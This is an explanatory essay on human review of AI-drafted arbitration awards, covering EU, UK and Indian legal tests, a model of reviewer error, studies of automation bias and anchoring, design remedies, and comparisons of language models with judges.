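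Failing the test for human involvement has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. The Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, which applies even if nobody invokes it. In the UK, an organisation may generally make a significant decision by machine alone, as long as it tells the person, lets them comment on the decision and contest it, and provides human intervention when they ask. The main restriction concerns sensitive data such as health records. A program could therefore decide a sole trader's invoice dispute more easily than an injury claim involving medical reports, because automating the injury decision would require explicit consent or one of a few other legal grounds.

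The UK test in Article 22A is well suited to AI-drafted awards because it concerns the human's part in the particular case. An individual could complain directly that the arbitrator had read nothing. Under SCHUFA, which depends on a pattern across many cases, that individual could lose even if the complaint were true. Proving what the arbitrator did would still be difficult under Article 22A, which protects only individuals.

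### Human review of complaints

Some EU laws allow an automated first decision but require human involvement when someone complains. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to have a complaints system for users whose posts or listings they have removed, or whose accounts they have suspended, for illegal content or a breach of their terms. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

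The ban on solely automated decisions applies to the complaints themselves, which suggests that a person has to contribute something to each one. A supervision requirement alone might be met by a team that watches over software as it works through thousands of complaints. It is uncertain how much the person has to contribute. The article requires more than a signature because the staff must be qualified, but a qualified employee who approves every suggestion in ten seconds might still satisfy its wording.

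Unlike Article 22, this rule protects companies too. Even a large furniture dealer could use it after losing its account over a supposedly counterfeit chair. The rule would not help a buyer whose parcel never arrived, because a refund decision is not about illegal content or a listing that breaks the platform's rules.

The revised EU directive on consumer dispute resolution is closer to arbitration because it covers approved bodies that resolve disputes between consumers and traders, including some that issue binding awards. According to the European Commission, the 2025 amendments require these bodies to tell the parties if they use automated means in deciding whether to take a case or how it should end. The parties can then ask for a human to review the outcome. Purely administrative tools do not trigger these rights, but simple rule-based software can, even though it falls outside the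 AI Act. Member states implement the directive through their own laws, so the details may differ between countries.

An AI-drafted award would trigger the duty to inform, since the program helps to determine the outcome. It is less clear what the right to review adds when an arbitrator has already signed the award. The body could say that the review has already taken place. A consumer could reasonably answer that a right to request review would be worthless if the signature she is complaining about were enough to satisfy it. A second reviewer who had not worked from the draft would serve the purpose better, but may cost too much for a small consumer claim.

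### The Indian draft regulations

India's Supreme Court published draft regulations on AI in courts on 3 June 2026. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*, the 57 regulations are the most detailed attempt by any judiciary to separate permitted from prohibited uses. Under the draft, AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment", and the human decision-maker alone is accountable for the result.

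Subservience is a demanding standard for AI-drafted decisions. If the program frames the issues and the judge only checks its text, the judge is following the program's work, not directing it. Accountability is much easier to establish, because even a judge who signs a draft without reading it is fully accountable for it. A court could therefore satisfy the accountability requirement without satisfying the subservience requirement. The Supreme Court returned to the subject in a judgment of 2 July 2026. It criticised two company-law tribunals for relying on invented AI material as though it were precedent, and held that AI may be used only "in aid of adjudication".

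The draft regulations are for courts, and the blog article by two Indian lawyers advises against copying them wholesale into arbitration. A court can regulate itself as one institution, whereas the parties' lawyers, the arbitrator and the arbitral institution all use AI for different purposes and have different duties. If an institution supplies the program and an arbitrator signs the draft it produces, a rule that keeps AI subservient to "the court" does not settle whose judgment should prevail, so the rule would have to name the arbitrator.

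### Four things a test can require

The laws differ mainly in whether they require the human's presence, authority, competence or actual influence on the decision. The agent who signs for Arbitrus is present but has no express power to change the award, and so lacks the authority that Article 14 requires of an overseer. An arbitrator who signs the $80,000 draft unread can change it and may be highly competent, but has not influenced its contents. That involvement could be inadequate under the UK test, SCHUFA and the Indian draft, but Article 14 gives little basis for objecting to it.

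Actual influence is the closest of the four to what parties expect from the arbitrator they appoint, and to the arbitration-law rule against delegation. It is also the hardest to check. A regulator can inspect a training certificate or a user's platform permissions, but influence depends on what the arbitrator read and thought. That may explain why the AI Act, which providers have to apply before any case begins, concentrates on authority and competence.

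| Test | Presence | Authority | Competence | Actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, with SCHUFA (individuals only) | Not enough | Required by the regulators' guidelines | Required by the regulators' guidelines | Required in effect: a machine output with a determining role can itself be the decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Someone must oversee the system | Required, including power to override | Required, with training and support | Not expressly required |
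| EU AI Act, recital 61 (guidance on judges) | Not enough | Implied | Not mentioned | Implied by "human-driven" |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A (individuals only) | Not enough | Not mentioned, but relevant to "meaningful" | Not mentioned, but relevant to "meaningful" | Probably required, unless regulations accept less |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) (complaints only) | Required | Implied by supervision | Required: "appropriately qualified" staff | Some contribution, of uncertain size |
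| Revised consumer ADR directive | Only if a party asks for review | Implied by review of the outcome | Depends on national law | Depends on how thorough the review must be |
| Indian draft regulations (courts only) | Not enough | Required, with sole accountability | Implied | Required: AI must be "subservient" |

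## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Laws that require a human to influence a decision are based on the assumption that the human will usually improve it. The effect of human review depends on how many wrong drafts reviewers correct and how many correct ones they make wrong. A simple model combines the two numbers.

Suppose a share *e* of the program's drafts are wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong drafts and turns a share *f* of the right drafts into wrong awards. The share of final awards that are wrong is then

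*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

where *e*(1 − *d*) is the errors the reviewer missed and (1 − *e*)*f* is the errors the reviewer added.

If a program drafts awards in 1,000 cases and gets 100 (10%) wrong, a reviewer who corrects 30% of those errors leaves 70. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 2% of the 900 correct drafts, that adds 18 errors, so 88 awards (8.8%) are wrong, which is fewer than without review. If the reviewer wrongly changes 5%, that adds 45 errors, so 115 awards (11.5%) are wrong, which is more than if the reviewer had signed every draft unread.

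Review breaks even when *f* = *ed*/(1 − *e*), which is about 3.3% in this example. The more accurate the program, the fewer right drafts the reviewer can spoil before review does more harm than good. If only 2% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer still corrects 30% of them, the break-even point falls to about 0.6%, or six spoiled drafts for every 1,000 right ones. The break-even point may be lower still on some narrow questions. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a legal problem from an earlier experiment on 61 US federal judges, and it made no errors.

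In the model, every award is either right or wrong and all errors are equally bad, so an award of $79,000 in the flooring dispute counts as no better than one of $80,000. A reviewer who stopped a few disastrous awards but added a larger number of trivial errors would look harmful, though many parties would welcome that reviewer.

It also assumes that *d* and *f* are the same in every case and do not change as the drafts improve. This is doubtful because people who rarely find an error tend to stop looking. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI than with a good one, which Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel". If arbitrators behave the same way, *d* will shrink along with *e*, and the break-even point will fall even faster.

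### The nearest experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which arbitrators review AI-drafted awards. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. A default judgment is a court's judgment against a defendant who never responds. Many of these cases come from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid consumer debts and sue to collect them. California requires a debt buyer to prove, among other things, who has owned the debt and when the debtor last paid. At the Los Angeles Superior Court, staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements in a file of around 55 pages.

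The researchers built a program that reports whether the file satisfies each requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the program. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the program were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster.

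That result shows that AI helps a human reviewer. Testing whether the reviewer also improves the AI's results requires comparing the students who had the program with the program alone.

| Requirement | Students alone | Program alone | Students with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment, and claim within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
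| Chain of ownership | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The students improved the program's results by one to three points on six requirements and worsened them by two points on the last. Worledge and colleagues do not claim the overall improvement is statistically significant.

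They also report that the students caught most of the program's mistakes, which makes the small improvement surprising. Averaged over the seven requirements, the program was wrong about 7.3% of the time and the students who used it about 6.3%. If the students corrected half of its mistakes, they removed about 3.6 points of error. Their error rate was only one point lower than the program's, so they must have added about 2.6 points by rejecting correct recommendations. That is a spoiling rate of nearly 3%, not far below the break-even point of 3.9% for those figures. The calculation is rough because it uses rounded numbers, but it suggests that spoiled drafts are a practical concern even with reviewers who are good at catching errors.

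The court itself had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. By contrast, the students who worked without AI rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. They had an explicit checklist and more than twice as much time as the court's staff, so the difference may reflect working conditions more than ability.

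The checklist also limits how far the study applies to arbitration. Students who misjudged the date of the last payment had still been prompted to consider it by a question on the screen. The study is therefore good evidence about checking findings of fact, but weak evidence about noticing a missing issue, such as waiver in the flooring dispute. The program also ran on GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models.

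In a much larger experiment in Pakistan, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and only a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. In a district with a median share of judges who had both the assistant and the specific training, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly and writing quality rose slightly.

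These results are encouraging for AI assistance, but they do not measure how many of the assistant's errors the judges caught. The judges mostly used it to research the law and improve their own text, so not many of them were reviewing a finished decision. Appeal rates also exclude errors that nobody appeals.

Sometimes no one reviews the draft. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes a letter from a US judge whose court issued a faulty order on 20 July 2025. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft it. Every draft in those chambers was supposed to go through several levels of review, including citation checks, but someone filed an early version before any review. In the model, *d* is zero for such a case, however careful the judge normally is.

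### When the machine is wrong

Researchers who study automation bias usually plant errors, because real ones may be too rare to study. Most of this work is on doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

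Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the machine's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions.

A radiologist who accepted all 40 suggestions would have been wrong 30% of the time. At the reported rates, the model puts the error rate at about 38% for the inexperienced group and 29% for the very experienced group. Review by the inexperienced group therefore added errors and review by the very experienced group barely reduced them, mainly because both groups also departed from many correct suggestions. The spoiling rate is inflated because the categories are finely graded and competent radiologists can disagree about them, as competent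 arbitrators can about waiver.

Reviewers trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the ChatGPT answers shown to some of the physicians, and those physicians scored significantly lower. The American Arbitration Association sensibly trains its arbitrators to review AI analyses, but this trial is a reason not to rely on training alone.

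Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 members of the public to judge whether defendants were guilty (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*). Each participant read witness statements in three cases and saw an assessment that supposedly came from an AI. In the third case the assessment contradicted the statements. Participants could confirm it or change it to a high, medium or low probability of guilt.

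Only 25 of the 150 accepted the wrong assessment, but just 58 reached the right answer. The other 67 chose "medium", apparently because they noticed a conflict between the AI and the witnesses and settled in between. An arbitrator who senses something wrong with the $80,000 draft could likewise award $70,000, and the institution would record an override even though the award was still wrong.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some contrary evidence from a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' cases for specialists. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The researchers took this as strong evidence against direct copying. The result is reassuring about copying in ordinary clinical work, but it does not establish that the doctors would have caught a serious error,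 because that part of the study did not test them with planted errors.

Kaya and Bogers likewise found that the Jobindex recruiters improved on their program. Recruiters who looked at its recommended candidates before searching for others produced lists that were fairer to both genders than the AI's lists or the recruiters' unaided ones. The recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of jobs involved. But the second search is a plausible explanation, because it gave them a chance to find candidates the program had left out.

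### What judges did with risk scores

Before language models could draft a judgment, researchers studied judges who received risk scores. The best evidence comes from randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment, which uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula then turns the scores into a bail recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first report on one of these trials, calls that trial the first real-world randomised test of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

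Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed about 1,900 hearings from that trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 24% when the judge had. The recommendation therefore had some influence, but it did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. Following it automatically would have been worse than having the judge decide without it, mostly because it called for cash bail too often. An older language model also did worse than the judge.

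In a later trial in Utah, judges disagreed with the assessment far more. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from that trial. When judges saw the recommendation, they required cash bail in 46.1% of all cases even though the recommendation was release without it. When they did not see it, the figure was 52.7%.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a similar pattern in Virginia, where judges received risk scores at sentencing. Judges changed some sentences in response to the scores, but they also systematically departed from the scores, for example by being lenient to young defendants rated as high risk. The scores did not detectably reduce reoffending or the use of prison.

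These judges used their own judgment, but that did not always produce better decisions. A court that measured only how often they disagreed with the score would have learned little about whether they were right to disagree.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) draws on the research of that period to argue that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies expect of them. It also argues that these policies make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the human as a safeguard and escape responsibility for the harm. Green was writing about government algorithms before the current generation of language models, and the Los Angeles study shows that reviewers with good tools can catch many errors. His second argument holds up better, because it requires only that reviewers catch fewer errors than the public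 believes. The American Arbitration Association has published nothing that would show how many errors its arbitrators catch.

### Why a draft may be harder to resist than a score

A judge who disagrees with a risk score can ignore it and write the same order as before. Disagreeing with a draft award takes more work, because the arbitrator has to rewrite it. The draft also contains reasons that all support its result, whereas a reviewer who doubts a score of 5 out of 6 will look for reasons in the file.

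Martin (2026), in *When AI quietly hijacks legal judgment*, calls an AI draft the most seductive anchor imaginable, because it looks like something a lawyer would write. An anchor is a number or answer that people see early and then stay too close to. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges that found anchoring. Some of the judges first ruled on a baseless motion claiming that a badly injured plaintiff's losses were below $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. They then awarded about 30% less on average than judges who had not seen the motion. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists further studies of anchoring in judges, along with confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

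If an irrelevant figure in a bad motion can do this, a proposed award of $80,000 with six pages of reasoning probably can too. But the proposed figure is usually relevant, and giving it weight is often right. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text worsens automation bias, but reports finding no direct test of this. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

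A reader can also check a reasoned draft, which is an advantage over a score. No passage in a file shows that someone is a 5 out of 6, but if a draft award states that the owner first reported the cracks on day 34, the arbitrator can open the email and see that it was day 24. The Los Angeles program helped its users in this way. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when they let people verify an answer, but can increase it when they only describe how the machine reached it.

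A reasoned draft should therefore make false statements easier to catch and omissions harder to catch. The flooring error is an omission, as are most failures to consider a defence, a line of cases or an inconvenient exhibit. None of the experiments described here tested whether reviewers notice such omissions in a legal decision.

### Ways to improve review

The most obvious remedy for anchoring is for the arbitrator to form a view before seeing the draft. Schlegel, a judge advising other judges, warns in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that turning to AI before reviewing the record can close off critical thinking. Agudo and colleagues tested the idea by having half of their participants judge each case before seeing the AI's assessment. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of this group gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first.

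Most of the benefit disappeared once the first group saw the assessment and could reconsider. At that stage, 43.2% settled on the right answer, against 34.2% of the other group at the same stage, a difference that could be due to chance. A second experiment with 260 people and easier cases again found that wrong advice distorted people's judgments less when they gave their own judgment first. Agudo and colleagues also cite work by Green and Chen in which people who estimated a defendant's risk both before and after seeing an algorithm's figure were more accurate than people who saw the figure first or not at all.

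Forming a view before seeing the AI's draft is therefore useful mainly if the arbitrator has a reason to hold on to that view. A platform could save the arbitrator's provisional outcome before displaying the draft, and require a written explanation if the signed award differs from it. This would take extra time in every case, including the majority in which the draft is right. For an $80,000 dispute with a few dozen pages of documents, half an hour reading the emails and the contract seems reasonable.

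A court in Shenzhen goes further and has the judge make an initial decision before the model writes reasons for it, which the judge then revises, according to Liu and Li's *How do judges use large language models?* (2025). The model cannot anchor the judge's initial choice of winner if it writes only afterwards. But it will also write plausible reasons for a bad decision, and Schlegel warns that a tool tends to build an argument around whatever conclusion the prompt suggests. The judges also have little time for revision. Zheng reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, or about three every working day, up by half from the previous year.

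A program could write two draft awards, one for each side, instead of one. The arbitrator would then have to choose between them, so signing without thinking would no longer be the easiest course. This might be especially good at exposing omissions. To write an award for the warehouse owner, the program would need a way around the notice clause. The best one in the file is the manager's reply, so the program would be much more likely to raise waiver. No one seems to have run an experiment on this with arbitrators or judges. The obvious risks are that one draft looks stronger because of its style, that the arbitrator splits the difference, or that a hopeless case gets a respectable-looking draft in its favour.

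The way a program presents its work also matters. In an experiment with 206 law students, *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) compared AI summaries of legal complaints with AI highlighting in the complaints themselves. According to Worledge and colleagues, highlighting cut the time for the task by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting keeps the reader in the original document, so an arbitrator who opens the email thread to read a highlighted date will probably see the manager's reply underneath.

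Warnings can help too, if they are specific. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green rating based on the opinions of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true effect could plausibly range from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

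An arbitration platform could add such ratings cheaply. They would work best on errors the other models detect. If all three also missed waiver, the flooring draft would get a green light, and the arbitrator might examine it even less closely than before.

Institutions can also use planted errors to check reviewers in daily work. Airport security software already inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether the screener reacts. An arbitral institution could occasionally send an arbitrator a closed case with a draft it knows to be wrong. Arbitrators who expected such tests would have a reason to stay alert, and the results would directly estimate *d*. Drafts the institution knows to be right would give an estimate of *f*.

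The medical trials show that planted errors measure vigilance well, but they don't show that regular tests make arbitrators more vigilant. The institution would also need to plant a fair number of errors. If arbitrators caught 15 out of 50, the estimate for *d* would be 30%, but the true figure could easily be anything from 19% to 44%. The planted errors must resemble the program's real ones, because a reviewer who finds every invented citation may still miss every defence the program left out. The tests must also never reach a real party, so it is safer to plant errors in closed files than in live cases.

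A minimum review time is easier to enforce, but the evidence for it is weaker. The Los Angeles students had more time than the court's staff and rejected far more defective cases, but they also had a checklist and recent training. Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters who deliberated more chose fairer lists. Neither finding proves that extra time was the cause. A platform can also record how long a file was open, but not whether anyone was reading it. It might be more useful to require the arbitrator to open every exhibit that either side relies on, and the institution to pay for the hours this takes. The five-day deadline and fixed fee under the American Arbitration Association's rules both discourage this.

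Reviewers with limited time may do better to check selectively. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers. Most tried to check every answer, which left about 15 seconds for each, and they found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on those areas and on borderline cases. An institution that knew its program often missed defences could tell its arbitrators to list the losing side's possible arguments before looking at the draft's list of issues.

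Tired or bored reviewers need different help. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. They suggest rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them do some of the work without AI to keep their skills. An arbitrator who decided every fifth case without seeing the program's draft would keep practising how to frame issues, and the institution could compare the decision with the draft. A Quinn Emanuel lawyer, writing about the AI Arbitrator for the American Arbitration Association, prefers to believe that arbitrators will be "extra vigilant" because they are part of an important experiment. That may be true of the first arbitrators, but the evidence on fatigue is about what happens once the work becomes routine.

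### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Publishing the override rate would cost an institution almost nothing, and parties would at least learn whether arbitrators ever change the result. But the rate depends on both the quality of the drafts and the quality of the review. In each of these hypothetical services, arbitrators change the outcome in 3% of cases.

| Drafts and reviewers | Drafts wrong | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Override rate | Final awards wrong |
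|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts, excellent reviewers | 3% | All | None | 3% | 0% |
| Weaker drafts, reviewers who miss most errors | 10% | 30% | None | 3% | 7% |
| Weaker drafts, reviewers who change only right ones | 10% | None | 3.3% | 3% | 13% |

A rising rate is no easier to interpret. In the example at the start of this section, a reviewer who wrongly changes 2% of correct drafts changes 4.8% of all outcomes and leaves 8.8% of awards wrong. A reviewer who wrongly changes 5% of correct drafts looks more independent, because they change 7.5% of all outcomes, but they leave 11.5% of awards wrong.

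Prison officials in Catalonia, Spain, use a program called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite a finding that the officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. About 18% of the inmates it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures do not prove that the officials are careless, because a group can be riskier than other inmates even if most of its members never reoffend. But the 3.2% alone does not show that the program is highly accurate, and the officials do not see its accuracy figures when they use it.

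Interpreting an override rate requires an independent way to tell which drafts were wrong. Planted errors provide this for test cases. For real cases, the blind second decisions mentioned earlier would work better if two or three arbitrators made them, so that a draft counts as wrong only when the arbitrators agree with one another but not with the draft. Cases in which the arbitrators disagree are also useful, because they show how much of the override rate reflects ordinary differences of opinion.

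Publication could also distort the figure. A company that wants to advertise accurate AI would prefer a low rate, while one worried about the SCHUFA ruling might prefer a high one. Either could influence the rate by choosing which arbitrators to appoint or which changes to count. Misleading the parties would be harder if the institution also had to publish the results of planted tests.

Institutions may feel little public pressure to provide any of this. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants rated algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones. Across the whole sample, this difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, it only narrowed.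 Customers may therefore see a service that spends two days reviewing each file as no fairer than one that spends two minutes, unless both have to publish how many errors they catch.

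## What would be gained or lost if no human decided?

If a human reviewer catches few of a program's errors and adds new ones, the parties pay more and wait longer for an award that is no better. That would be a strong reason to remove the human, but institutions have not published the error rates it depends on. The other arguments for full automation concern cost, speed, access for people with small claims, and consistency.

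### Cost, speed and access

Removing the arbitrator would save little time in the flooring dispute, because the arbitrator's review takes up less than a tenth of the timetable under the American Arbitration Association's rules. It might not save money either, since Arbitrus would charge twice as much as the association for this dispute.

Automation has much more to offer in small claims. A homeowner who wants $900 back from a decorator will not pay $2,500 to file, but a program can decide an additional case at very little cost. Without automation, the homeowner often gets no decision, so a program somewhat less accurate than a good arbitrator might still be an improvement. Broyde and Mei argue that AI would make arbitration more accessible by lowering costs and would put the parties on more equal terms.

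But cheap decisions also help businesses that file claims in bulk, so whether automation helps the weaker side depends on who files. Estonia's fast procedure, for example, improved access to justice for consumer lenders until judges took their cases out of it.

Some people would accept a program's decision to get a faster ruling. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat describes waiting months for a trial over a traffic ticket and writes that he would have taken an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot". He suggests that courts try AI in minor cases if all parties consent. His example is favourable to automation because he had little to lose and was contesting the ticket mostly on principle.

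### AI and judges on the same cases

The best-known comparisons of AI with judges reuse experiments that other researchers had already run on judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The legal question was whether a general who supplied an army was guilty of aiding its crimes only if he had "specifically directed" his help towards them. Some judges received a precedent that required this, and others one that did not. The experimenters also described the defendant either as remorseful and working for reconciliation or as unrepentant and mocking the tribunal, a difference that had no legal relevance.

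The judges gave little weight to the precedent and were more likely to rule for the sympathetic defendant. Law students who took the same test followed the precedent and were not swayed by sympathy, and neither was GPT-4o. Posner and Saran call the approach of the students and GPT-4o "formalism", meaning that the decision follows the legal rule regardless of what else might seem relevant. They tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges but failed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

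Their second study, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary case. A passenger was seriously injured in a car crash, and a court valued her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. The experimenters wrote eight versions of the case. Half were heard in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the law of the place of the accident. The others were heard in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both parties lived. The versions also varied in where the accident happened and which party deserved more sympathy.

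In the original experiment, 61 federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide one version. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same file 25 times for each version, and it followed the law in all 200 runs. They repeated the test with other models.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
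| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The two best models date from 2025, and there is no obvious reason current ones would do worse on a problem like this. GPT-5's result also held up when Posner and Saran told the model it was in an experiment and asked it to consider sympathy directly. They checked for signs that it had seen the original study in training and found none.

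The judges worked at a disadvantage because they had only 50 minutes and lacked the clerks and colleagues they would normally have. The task also covered only a small part of deciding a case. An earlier judge had already found the facts, and the parties' briefs identified the issue and argued both sides of it. A program that scores perfectly on a question someone else has framed might still fail to notice a missing issue, such as waiver in the flooring dispute.

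Consistency does not guarantee correct decisions. GPT-4.1 was right every time under South Dakota's standard but wrong every time under Wyoming's rule, possibly because it always favoured the law of the state where both parties lived. A human arbitrator's fixed mistaken belief affects only that arbitrator's cases, whereas a program repeats its mistake in every similar case it decides.

Different models can also each be consistent but give opposite answers. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five AI systems gave advice 158,388 times on whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal, when the other side could receive full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The models were giving advice rather than deciding disputes, and a model that recommends breach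 might still order full damages for it. But the result suggests that the choice of provider could sometimes determine which view of contracts is applied. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues more generally that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even for interpreting a contract term.

### Why agreement is not the same as being right

The judges' score of 52% depends on what counts as following the law. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that South Dakota's standard had only one correct answer, because it requires judges to weigh several connections with each state. A judge who chose the law of the place of the accident may have been using the discretion the standard allows. If so, the gap between the judges and GPT-5 is smaller than it appears in the table.

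The judges also seem to have disliked the cap on damages. Only 31% of them applied it, though 46% would have done so if they had all followed the law as the experimenters understood it. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. In 2019, shortly after the judges took part, the Kansas Supreme Court held that the cap violated the right to a jury trial. That doesn't make the judges right about the law at the time, but a decision-maker that applies every rule exactly as written will also apply the bad ones.

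Agreement with past awards is an even weaker test of accuracy, because courts rarely correct arbitrators' mistakes and the mistakes stay in the record. Suppose arbitrators decided 90 of 100 old cases correctly, each case had only two possible results, and an institution reports that a program agrees with the arbitrators in 90% of them. The program is right in all 100 cases if the ten disagreements are the cases the arbitrators got wrong, but in only 80 if they are all cases the arbitrators got right.

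Asking another AI to mark the program's work does not avoid this problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the written exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o marked the answers consistently higher than the human examiners did and largely overlooked the legal weaknesses they had found. GPT-4o was already an old model by then, and newer ones may mark better. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark based on German legal problems, more sensibly checks whether an AI marker differs from human markers by more than they differ from one another. An arbitral institution could apply the same test to its own program by having several arbitrators make blind second decisions.

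### Someone to answer for the award

When a named human arbitrator decides a case, the losing party knows who was responsible. That responsibility is limited, because arbitrators in many countries have broad immunity from being sued over their awards. The warehouse owner could not normally recover its $20,000 from an arbitrator who overlooked waiver. But an arbitrator has to disclose conflicts of interest, can lose the appointment for bias, and has a reputation to protect.

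*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of adjudication in which language models help write judicial opinions while the judge keeps "ultimate epistemic control and responsibility". But a person can easily be held responsible for a decision they have little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it.

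An arbitrator who signs the mistaken $80,000 draft could be in that position. The institution chose the program, the deadline and the fee, but the arbitrator's name is on the award. The comparison is imperfect because this arbitrator had full power to rewrite the draft and a duty to read the file. It fits better if the deadline made a proper review impossible, and it fits best for the agent who signs for Arbitrus.

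If there were no human to blame, complaints would go to the provider, which alone can fix the program. The provider could promise compensation for certain errors and insure against them, which few arbitrators would do. A program is also easier to investigate than a person. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes the economist Sendhil Mullainathan's point that nobody can reliably test human judges for bias by having them decide the same case twice with only the defendant's race changed. An auditor could, however, run the flooring dispute through the program 1,000 times with the parties' names swapped.

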